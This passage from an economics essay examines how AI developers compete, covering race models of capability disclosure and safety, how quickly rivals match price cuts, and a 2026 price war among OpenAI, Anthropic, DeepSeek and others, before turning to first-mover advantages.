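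Rivals also can't tell whether a developer has paused training just by watching how busy its data center is. The chips may be busy serving customers after training has stopped, or idle because the developer has moved training to rented capacity elsewhere.

The errors in Bagwell's model are also accidental, whereas a developer chooses what to announce and may want to mislead. Fan and colleagues consider a firm that might be feeding false prices to its rival's spy. They find no equilibrium in which the rival can always infer the true price from the spy's report, though the report still influences the rival. Developers could make their promises more credible with evidence that is hard to fake, for instance by giving outside evaluators access to their systems.

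### When revealing capability calms a race

A developer that wants rivals to respond to its move needs them to see it. But if they also see how capable the developer is, they may respond by taking more risks. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model this problem for two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Neither state moves first. They examine how the danger changes if each state learns the other's capability before choosing how careful to be.

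Each state starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology, which goes well with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1. If the rival wins without a disaster, the loser gets 1 − η, where η, called enmity, measures how much a state minds losing.

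Much depends on decisiveness, written as m in the model, which is how far a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A state whose performance is ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 95% of the time when m is 30. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

In an extremely decisive race with public capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.45 it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.09 a 90% chance. If capabilities are secret, each state has to choose its safety level from its own capability alone. A very capable state then stays fairly careful even when its rival is close behind, because it doesn't know how close the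 rival is.

So revealing capabilities makes the race safer when the states are far apart and more dangerous when they are close. Averaged over all gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, secrecy becomes safer once m passes 6. Even in an extremely decisive race, secrecy is safer on average only if capabilities vary widely enough between states. The race is safest when neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help it.

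Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it to think. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Openness about the real gap might have calmed that race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 intensified a race instead. It showed the American government, which had been in no hurry, that the race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

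The danger in the model also rises if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running a risky test before the race ends. Each state's caution then slows it just as much but prevents only part of the danger, so both take less care. This version probably describes AI developers better, since several of them run powerful AI systems at the same time.

It can be hard for a developer to show rivals what it is doing without also showing how far ahead it is. To prove that it has paused training, for example, it may have to reveal how capable its latest model is. A rival that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up, while one that learns it is only slightly behind has a reason to use the pause to overtake.

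## How quick matching cancels a price cut

As in the pricing game, a price cut raises profit until rivals respond and often lowers it afterwards. Whether the cut is profitable overall depends on how long rivals take to respond.

### The break-even response lag

In the earlier price model, each firm sells 1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ units a year and production costs nothing. Suppose both firms charge 1. Each sells 0.5 units and earns 0.5, the most each can earn when both charge the same price. Firm 1 then cuts its price to 0.75, its best response to a price of 1. It sells 0.75 units and earns 0.5625. When firm 2 matches the cut, each firm sells 0.625 units and earns 0.469.

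Firm 1 therefore gains 0.0625 a year until firm 2 responds and loses 0.03125 a year afterwards. Suppose the product stays on sale for a time T after the cut, firm 2 takes a time L to respond, and early and late profits count equally. The cut breaks even when 0.0625 × L = 0.03125 × (T − L), which gives L = T/3. If the product is replaced after six months, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes longer than two months to match it. If the rival takes eight days, as OpenAI may have done in November 2026, the cut is profitable only if the product has less than 24 days left on sale.

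If the product is never replaced, the later losses go on forever, and only discounting limits them. At a discount rate of r a year, the cut pays if L is greater than ln(1.5)/r, or about 0.405/r. At 10% a year, that is about four years.

Short product lives therefore favor the firm that cuts its price, because the losses end when a new product arrives. This assumes prices recover then. If both firms keep their low prices for the next product, the losses continue and the break-even lag is longer.

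The result also depends on the starting price. The table shows the same calculation for lower starting prices, with firm 1 in each case making the cut that would be most profitable if nobody answered.

| Price before | Price after the cut | Profit before | Profit until matched | Profit after matching | Break-even lag for a six-month product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.469 | 2.0 months |
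| **0.90** | 0.725 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.462 | 3.1 months |
| **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.455 | 4.3 months |
| **0.667** | No profitable cut | 0.444 | – | – | – |

When both firms set prices at the same time, prices settle at 0.667. The closer prices already are to that level, the smaller the gain from a cut relative to the loss that follows. At 0.667, a cut doesn't raise the firm's profit even if the rival never responds, unless the firm's costs have fallen.

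Quick matching deters large price cuts more than small ones. If a product sells for six months, a cut from 1 to 0.95 breaks even when the rival takes just under ten days to match it, because both firms lose very little when both charge 0.95. But the cut raises the first firm's profit by only 4.5% until the rival matches it.

### When the rival can do more than match

Exact matching is an assumption. Firm 2 would earn slightly more by charging 0.69 than by matching a price of 0.75. If it did, and both prices then did not change, the break-even lag for the first cut in the table would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 months.

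*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) works out how two firms selling identical products would respond to each other if they took turns setting prices. Each price stands for two periods, so the rival can always respond to it before it changes. Each firm considers only its rival's current price and ignores earlier prices.

In their worked example, firms can charge any multiple of one-sixth from 0 to 1. Two firms that both charge 1/2, the monopoly price, earn 4.5 each per period. If one of them cuts to 1/3, it takes the whole market and earns 8. Its rival then cuts to 1/6, and the first firm sells nothing. Each firm now wants the other to return to 1/2 first, because whichever does so sells nothing until the other follows. This is a *war of attrition*, in which each player wants the other to give way first and both lose by waiting. On average, the first firm does no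 better in this contest than if it gave way at once. Giving way at once would leave it with 8 over three periods, compared with 13.5 if it had kept its price at 1/2.

As in the three-move pricing game, the rival's response is believable because it serves the rival's own interest. Undercutting the first firm is the rival's best way to win back its customers.

Besides high prices, the same example has another stable outcome, in which prices fall and rise in a cycle. If each firm expects the other to keep cutting even if it holds its own price, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Eventually one firm raises its price back to 5/6, and the cycle starts again. A first cut could therefore be a mistake or a sensible precaution, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Maskin and Tirole show that even with these cycles, two firms that behave alike and care enough about future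 profits together earn at least about half the monopoly profit.

In their model, commitment can also be harmful. A firm that has bound itself to a price can't respond when a rival undercuts it, so each firm would choose the shortest price contracts possible. When firms compete on quantity, as in Stackelberg's model, a longer commitment helps the firm that makes it.

### What lets a price cut survive

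A price cut can still raise a firm's profit after rivals respond if the firm has lower costs that they cannot match. Suppose both firms in the earlier example have a unit cost of 0.2 and charge 0.80, and firm 1 then reduces its unit cost to zero. It would earn 0.480 by keeping its price. If both firms instead adjust their prices until neither wants to change, firm 1 charges 0.693, firm 2 charges 0.773, and firm 1 earns 0.481. Firm 1 still gains slightly from its cut because firm 2's higher costs make it unwilling to cut its own price by more than a quarter as much. If firm 2 later also reduces its unit cost to zero, both firms will charge 0.667 and each will earn 0.444. That is less than firm 1 earned while it alone had low costs, but more than the 0.36 that each earned before.

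Lower costs don't always lead to lower prices. In one of Maskin and Tirole's equilibria, the price can stay the same after costs fall, since each firm fears starting a price war. In another example, a high-cost firm sells to less than half the market so that its low-cost rival has less reason to cut its price.

A price cut can also last if rivals are short of capacity. Maskin and Tirole point out that a firm that can supply only half the market at the monopoly price can't win its customers back by cutting its own price, because it has nothing extra to sell. The threat of a price war therefore deters cuts only if firms have more capacity than they normally use. In an extension of the model, firms build spare capacity that they never use, only to discourage each other from cutting prices. AI developers could deter price cuts in the same way by keeping servers free to take on a rival's customers.

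The cut may also bring in customers who were not buying from anyone. If production costs nothing, each firm's sales must rise by a third for a matched 25% cut to leave profits unchanged. In the first example they rise by only a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625 units, so both firms earn less. The required increase grows with the unit cost. If that cost is half the original price, the same cut halves the profit on each sale, so sales must double.

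Finally, some of the customers who switched may stay. In the first example, firm 1's sales fall from 0.75 to 0.625 units when firm 2 matches its price. If firm 1 kept a third of the sales it would otherwise lose, it would then earn 0.5, as much as before the cut, and would keep everything it gained before firm 2 responded.

### An experiment on reply speed

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested directly whether fast replies discourage players from taking advantage of each other. They paired students anonymously for 60-second periods, with a new partner each time. The students chose between two options that correspond to holding and cutting in the pricing game. When both held, each earned points at a rate of 10. When only one cut, that player earned 14 or 18 and the other earned nothing. When both cut, each earned 4 or 8.

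In one version, players could see each other's choices and switch at any moment. In another, each period had eight turns, so a player had to wait an eighth of the period to respond. In a third, each player chose once, without seeing the other's choice. The possible earnings and the period length were the same in all three.

The table shows the share of time the median player spent with both sides holding, once behavior had settled. The last two columns apply to the version with free switching. The second-to-last column gives the point at which a cut breaks even, calculated from the median reply time of 0.62 seconds.

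| Points if only one cuts / if both cut | Free switching | Eight turns | One choice | Seconds left when a cut breaks even | Seconds left when holding actually ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14 / 4** | 93% | 75% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **18 / 4** | 89% | 50% | 0% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **14 / 8** | 91% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| **18 / 8** | 81% | 0% | 0% | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Players who could respond at once waited until almost the end to cut, at about the point where a cut became profitable. The same reasoning suggests that price cuts are most tempting late in a product's life, when rivals have little time to respond.

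Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of turns from 2 to 60, using the 18 / 4 payoffs. Holding never became common when a reply took a quarter or a half of the period. It rose almost linearly as the forced lag got shorter, and with one-second turns it came close to its level under free switching. If a partner would otherwise hold throughout, a cut at the start of the period would break even only if the reply took 43% of the period. Players stopped holding at much shorter lags, presumably because each also worried that the other would cut first. A firm that relies only on the break-even lag may therefore be too confident that its rival will hold.

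Strict backward induction predicts that players will cut from the start in every version with a fixed number of turns. Friedman and Oprea explain the difference by supposing that players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. When replies are fast, a player who plans to hold to the end can lose only a little if the other cuts first, while one who cuts much too early gives up a lot.

Fast replies also made it easy to escape low payoffs. Of the pairs that did not start with both players holding, 95% reached that state at some point, typically within three seconds. A player who switched to holding risked very little, since they could switch back if the other didn't follow. In a market, fast replies would help firms raise prices as well as keep them high.

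The experiment is strong evidence that speed matters, because little else changed between the versions. But each student faced only one opponent, had only two options, and knew exactly what each combination would pay. A developer with several rivals might not know which of them would match a cut, or how long each would take.

### When one firm reprices faster than another

Firms can also differ in how fast they respond. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers over about a year and a half. Two of the retailers could change prices at any hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the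 weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest one.

Brown and MacKay explain this pattern with a model in which the slower firm trades off its profits before and after the faster firm responds, as in the break-even calculation. In their example, each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If both firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. If one firm can also change its price halfway through each period, the slower firm charges 1.20 and earns 1.08, while the faster firm charges 1.10 and earns 1.21. If the faster firm can respond instantly, the slower firm charges 1.50 and the faster firm charges 1.25.

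The slower firm knows that the faster one will undercut whatever price it sets, so it has less to gain from a low price. Both firms earn more than they would if they were equally fast, but the faster one gains more, as the follower did in the earlier model of price leadership. The retail data fit this account but do not prove it. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause of the price differences, but the slower retailers might charge more because their customers care less about price.

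The outcome is less clear when both firms are equally fast. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices return to 1 if both firms reprice at the same moments and neither can commit to a rule for responding. In Maskin and Tirole's model, two equally fast firms can keep prices high because they take turns, so each can respond while the other's price is fixed. Friedman and Oprea's equally fast players also mostly held. So high prices don't require one firm to be faster, as long as each can respond to the other instead of both resetting their prices at the same time.

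Software can also produce high prices by committing a firm to a rule. In the same example, suppose each firm programs its software to charge 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, which is the monopoly price, and neither firm can gain by changing its rule. Many other pairs of rules are also stable, so the model doesn't predict that firms will end up with this one. Brown and MacKay cite some supporting evidence from fuel retailing, where Assad and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms raised prices in two-seller markets only if both sellers used them.

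### Who pays for the high prices

Friedman and Oprea give an example of how fast matching can hurt buyers. In the early 1990s, airlines began using a computerized system that let them monitor each other's fares and quickly change their own. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep fares high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

The harm is hard to measure because price records don't show the cuts that firms decided against. Brown and MacKay estimated it by fitting a model to the five retailers and simulating what would have happened if all five had set prices at the same time. Compared with the simulation, the retailers' actual pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' net benefit from buying by 4%.

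Quick price matching is also hard for competition law to address. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article that MacKay co-wrote, argues that algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level even if firms do not collude. A regulator that looks only for secret agreements could therefore miss the problem. But slowing down every response would also hurt some customers, because when one firm becomes more efficient and cuts its price, fast matching brings lower prices to its rivals' customers sooner.

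## Price cuts by AI developers and the answers to them

Before 2026, the large American developers rarely changed a model's price once it was on sale. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. In a given week, the chance that a seller changed a model's price was 5.5% for open-weight models and 1.8% for closed ones, which are available only from their developer and its partners.

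AI developers had fought price wars before. In May 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and Alibaba, Baidu and other large Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its leading reasoning model, by 80%.

### The sequence in 2026

The table shows the main moves of 2026 in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first, then the output price. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. The American prices up to September come from Woolf's timeline. The last column gives the response lag if the move was an answer to a rival, though developers have seldom confirmed that it was.

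| Date | Move | Earlier price | New price | Possible response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | DeepSeek makes a discount on V4 Pro permanent | 1.74 / 3.48 | 0.435 / 0.87 | – |
| **Late May** | Xiaomi cuts MiMo-V2.5 | – | Up to 99% lower | About a week after DeepSeek |
| **24 July** | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | 5 / 25 (Opus 4.8) | 5 / 25 | – |
| **30 July** | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 | About nine weeks after DeepSeek |
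| **10 August** | Anthropic cancels a planned rise for Sonnet 5 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 11 days after the Luna cut |
| **17 August** | DeepSeek raises V4 Pro's output price | 0.87 | 3.96 at peak hours, 1.98 otherwise | – |
| **21 August** | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 5 / 30 | 4 / 20 | Four weeks after Opus 5 |
| **22 September** | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 | Same day as Opus 5.5 |
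| **22 September** | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 | 4 / 20 | Same day as GPT-6 Sol |
| **9 November** | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 | – |
| **17 November** | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 | Eight days after Fable 5.2 |

Some of these lags depend heavily on which date one counts from. OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after it went on sale on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch.

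A rival can also answer without changing its price. At the end of July, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* called Anthropic the clearest holdout in the price war. Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5 at a temporary low price that was due to rise in September. Eleven days after the Luna cut, it cancelled the increase. This kept the list price unchanged but made Sonnet 5 cheaper from September than customers had been told to expect.

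Opus 5 was a price cut only for customers who would otherwise have bought Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as "frontier intelligence" at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). But Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 at the same price, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

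The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released another cheap rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It cost about $2 and $10, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). The previous version, Kimi K3, cost $3 and $15.

### DeepSeek's permanent price lasted 12 weeks

DeepSeek's 75% discount on V4 Pro was due to end on 31 May, but the company made it permanent about a month after launching the model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*. Xiaomi, a phone and electric car maker that also develops AI models, then cut its own prices by up to 99%.

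Chang's *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers* reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 processed 1.7 trillion tokens (about 240 billion a day) on OpenRouter in the week after the announcement, more than ten times as many as the week before. The only sign that the gain lasted comes from Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, a short summary compiled from five sources, which puts all of Xiaomi's models together at about 760 billion tokens a day, apparently in early September. Usage of many other models was growing at the time, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to the price.

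DeepSeek was already reversing its price cuts by then. At the end of June it announced a surcharge that would roughly double V4 Pro's output price at peak hours, to $1.77 (Jiang 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reports that the much larger August increase raised that peak price to $3.96, more than the $3.48 DeepSeek charged before any discount. The smaller V4 Flash went from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times.

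DeepSeek called its price permanent, but the price lasted only about 12 weeks, so the label committed DeepSeek to very little. Xiaomi had cut its own prices to compete with DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek most likely raised its prices because it was short of computing capacity. It linked the increase to rising usage, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*, and the design of the new prices supports the capacity explanation. Peak rates apply from 9 to 12 and from 2 to 6 Beijing time. DeepSeek later exempted weekends, as The Standard's *DeepSeek applies off-peak API pricing on weekends, slashing bills by half* reports, so peak rates now cover 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A company that mainly wanted more revenue from each customer would have less reason to give such large discounts when its servers are less busy.

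DeepSeek announced the increase on 6 August, a week after OpenAI cut the price of Luna. If prices are strategic complements, OpenAI's cut should have pushed DeepSeek's price down. But DeepSeek had planned the surcharge before the Luna cut, so it was probably reacting to its own crowded servers rather than to OpenAI. DeepSeek is still an example of a rival with too little spare capacity to join a price war.

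### What happened after the Luna cut

After an 80% price cut, usage has to rise fivefold to keep revenue unchanged, and more than that to keep profit unchanged. If a million input tokens cost OpenAI $0.10 to process, the cut from $1.00 to $0.20 would shrink its margin from $0.90 to $0.10, and usage would have to rise ninefold to keep profit the same.

The best evidence on how customers responded is *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a study by the marketplace itself, OpenRouter. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers got 50% off Luna and the mid-sized model Terra. In addition to this discount, OpenAI cut its list prices on 30 July, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Sol, the largest of the three models, stayed at full price and served as a comparison. The study compares average daily usage during the OpenRouter discount with usage from 8 to 26 July. The spending figures in the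 last row are rough calculations from the discounts and assume that the mix of input and output stayed the same.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total discount from 30 July** | 90% | 60% | None |
| **Daily tokens compared with before** | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| **Daily spending compared with before** | At least 1.4 times | At least 2.2 times | 1.1 times |

Usage rose enough to increase what customers spent on both models. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens grew from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' share and the rest from OpenAI's other models.

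The three models went on sale on 9 July, so the earlier period covers their first weeks, when few customers had tried them. Usage of a new small model might have grown quickly even at full price. Sol's flat usage is evidence against this explanation, though developers may adopt expensive and cheap models on different schedules.

Usage also stayed high after OpenRouter's discount ended and Luna's price there doubled, from 90% off to 80% off. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during the discount, only 32% used either model in the six days after it ended. But those who stayed were heavy users, and average daily usage of the two models was 38% higher than during the discount.

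The six days from 15 to 20 August are a poor test of whether OpenAI's gain would last if a rival responded, because DeepSeek's price increase took effect on 17 August. V4 Flash output then cost more than Luna output at peak hours. OpenAI kept its new customers in a week when its main low-price rival became several times more expensive. It is unknown whether those customers would have stayed if DeepSeek had matched the cut.

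In *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*, however, Lv (2026) wrote for the financial news service Yicai on 7 August that the cut had failed to stop OpenAI from losing developers. Lv's evidence was that V4 Flash had processed about three times as many tokens as Luna on OpenRouter that week (11.31 trillion against 3.54 trillion). A single week's totals cannot show whether OpenAI was gaining or losing developers. Yicai's conclusion was wrong at least for OpenRouter, whose before-and-after figures cover the same week and show OpenAI's share of tokens rising from 7.1% to 12.4% over the discount period.

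OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and many businesses buy from OpenAI directly. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, can see some of those purchases. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), 40.6% of firms using Ramp paid OpenAI in October 2026, the same share as a year earlier. The share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8%. So among these firms, OpenAI's price cuts neither followed a loss of customers over the year nor produced a gain, while Anthropic, which had held out longest against cutting prices, grew fastest. These figures do not measure how much each firm spends.

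### How strongly demand responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. If it is −1, a small price cut raises the quantity sold just enough to keep revenue the same. If demand responds more strongly, such as at −2, a small cut raises revenue.

How strongly customers respond to price is hard to estimate because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which can make customers look indifferent to price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. One company might charge less than another, or change its price while the other doesn't. Using 32,539 daily observations from 2025, they related each seller's daily tokens to its price, allowing for speed, delay and the length of text it accepted.

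| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models and sellers on the same day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The same, after removing fixed differences between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Sellers of the same model on the same day, after removing fixed differences between sellers | −1.11 | 0.22 |

They prefer the last estimate, but its margin of error runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, which is too wide to show whether a price cut raises or lowers a seller's revenue. Some of the response to a cut also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a seller for the customer partly by price.

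Much of that response comes from customers switching between sellers of an identical product. Switching adds nothing to total demand for AI, so total demand must respond less. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises total spending on it, applies to AI in the short run. They leave open whether it applies over several years, as firms learn what to use the models for.

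Lisk (2026) estimated demand differently, grouping models into broader products and including closed ones. He found an average elasticity of only −0.78, which means that a small price cut reduces revenue. He also found that customers were about 15 times as responsive to price changes among models of the same type, open or closed, as across the two types. If so, a price cut by DeepSeek should draw customers mostly from other open models like Xiaomi's, which would give Xiaomi more reason than OpenAI to answer within a week.

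The Luna discount's results look similar to these estimates. A 13.8-fold rise after a 90% cut implies an elasticity of about −1.1, and Terra's figures imply about −1.9. But some of the gains came from rivals that had not yet responded, so a cut that rivals matched would have brought in less.

By autumn nearly everyone had cut prices, and total spending stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, however, token use rose by 39% while spending was roughly flat. Growth in token spending also slowed in Ramp's data, from 42% in July to only 1.5% across August and September, even though usage kept rising.

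Flat revenue and rising usage mean lower profits for the industry unless the cost of producing a token falls as fast as its price. One would expect this pattern of revenue and usage after a round of matched price cuts, but it could also occur if businesses had reached their AI budgets for the year.

Rising usage is also weak evidence that a price cut worked. China's Zhipu AI raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and its usage grew by 400%, according to Chinese brokerage figures that Lv cites. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that usage could rise whether a developer cut its prices or raised them.

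### Falling costs or rivalry

OpenAI credited Luna's 80% price cut to greater efficiency. Its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives two figures, both for work done with Sol. Rewriting low-level code helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and experiments made it over 15% more efficient at generating tokens. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, costs would fall by only about 30%. The announcement also mentions other improvements without giving figures, but they would have to be very large to explain the rest of the cut.

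The long-run trend in AI prices doesn't explain the 80% cut in Luna's price either. The research organization Epoch AI calculates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023 (Lazarevič, *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*). At that rate, an 80% fall takes seven or eight months, but OpenAI had announced Luna's first price only five weeks before the cut.

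The simplest explanation is that Luna launched at a price well above its cost and cheaper rivals forced OpenAI to give up most of the margin. Woolf observes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. OpenAI may also have misjudged demand at launch, or may have planned the cut from the start.

The case that falling costs explain the price cut is stronger for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the model needed less computing power than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this. The price per token fell by 20%, but Lazarevič reports a typical task became about 40% cheaper because the model also used fewer tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol that day, too soon for it to be an answer, but both companies were competing with the same Chinese developers, and that competition may have determined when they passed on their savings.

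Quality changed along with price in nearly all these cases. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol, but Woolf judged its performance poor, and OpenAI replaced it after a week with the much better GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price. A customer who switched to OpenAI at the end of September might have come for the price, the better model or both. OpenRouter's July discount shows the effect of price more clearly because the models stayed the same, although DeepSeek released an improved V4 Flash at nearly the same time as the Luna cut.

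List prices can also mislead because they don't show which models customers buy. YipitData, a company that sells market data, estimates that the average price paid per token fell by only 6% in roughly the first half of 2026, after falling by 39% in the second half of 2025. This average can fall without any developer cutting a price if customers move to a cheap model that has improved, and it can hold steady despite large cuts on other models if customers move to a better, more expensive one.

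### Small models and top models

The steepest cuts were all to small or cheap models, while OpenAI's best model became much more expensive over the same months. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15 in March. GPT-5.5 arrived in April at $5 and $30, as Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* reports, and GPT-6 Astra launched in September at $10 and $50. By July, however, Luna offered about the same quality as GPT-5.4, by one benchmark index that Tom's Hardware cites, for about a thirteenth of the price.

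Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, tracked OpenRouter for about six weeks and found that roughly 80% of tokens went to models with an input price below $1 per million, and only 3.3% to those at $5 or more. But a million input tokens at Fable 5's price of $10 bring in as much revenue as 50 million at Luna's reduced price. A developer can therefore make a deep cut to the price of a small model and still keep much of its revenue, as long as customers don't decide that the small model is good enough for work they now give to the large one.

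The first price cuts on top models were partly hidden in the rate for "cached" text, which the model has already processed. Developers charge less for this text than for new input. The rate matters when a program uses a model to write software, because the program sends the whole conversation again at every step. On 1 September, Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 at $10 for input and $50 for output but cut its cached rate from $1 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70–75% cheaper for such work, but that would require cached text to make up nearly the whole bill. If 97 of every 100 tokens were cached, two were new input and one was output, the saving would be about 44%. Two days after Anthropic's cut, OpenAI launched Astra with a cached rate of $1, the same as Anthropic's old rate. On 29 September, OpenAI halved the cached rate of its cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% of the input price, the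 same proportion that Anthropic had set for Opus 5.5 a week before.

Both companies cut the headline price of their top models only in November. These 20% cuts were much smaller than Luna's, but they may matter more to the companies' profits. Anthropic's stock market listing filing, as cited by Freedom Bunker, shows that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered usage. Lower token prices therefore quickly reduce what it earns from existing customers. The OpenRouter figures for the week of 16 November are too early to show whether Anthropic kept any customers it won before OpenAI reached the same price.

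## What an advantage needs to outlast imitation

Rivals can match a list price within days, so a price cut seldom gives a lasting advantage by itself. The first mover also needs something rivals can't copy quickly, or customers who stay after rivals have copied the move. *First‐mover advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) surveyed the research on what protects first movers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the survey pointed to a lead in technology, control of scarce assets and customer loyalty. It also found the evidence weak, because many researchers took a large market share as proof that going first was an advantage, and few had looked at profits.

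### How each protection works and fails

A firm that starts early gains experience, which can lower its costs. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. A leader that has made 2 million units then has unit costs 20% lower than a rival that has made 1 million. But if each firm makes another 8 million, the totals become 10 million and 9 million, and the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 3%. The leader keeps its advantage only if it continues to sell much more than its rival. New technology can also make old experience worthless. In *First mover advantage*, an encyclopedia entry written for a 2010 edition, Lieberman warns that a technological lead is hard to maintain in fast-moving industries because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer.

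An early firm can also buy up scarce inputs, such as raw materials or the best sites. Lieberman considers this appealing in theory but says it rarely gives a large advantage in practice. One reason is that the pioneer has to choose before anyone knows what the market will need. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, note that early entrants may acquire the "wrong" resources, which lose their value as the market develops. An AI developer that buys many chips takes the risk that a better chip will appear a year later. A site with a large power connection is probably a safer purchase, because any future chip will need electricity.

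*Lock-in* keeps customers with a supplier even after a rival offers something as good, because switching takes money or effort. A business may have built its software around one model, trained its staff to use it or signed a long contract. A rival then has to offer enough to make switching worthwhile. Lock-in weakens if rivals copy the supplier's interface or if customers use software that can send the same request to any model.

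Some products, such as social networks, also become more useful as more people use them. These network effects can protect a leader even from a fast follower. But they make going first risky, because a pioneer that misjudges what customers want may find its product hard to change later. AI models probably have weaker network effects than social networks, because a person who uses a model to draft letters gains little when a stranger does the same.

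Reputation protects a pioneer because customers who have used its product know that it works and are less sure about later ones. This protection is stronger when a rival's product is harder to judge. A software developer can try a new AI model in an afternoon, so reputation should matter little for simple tasks. It should matter more where failures are rare and expensive, because an afternoon's testing is unlikely to reveal them.

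### How often pioneers kept their markets

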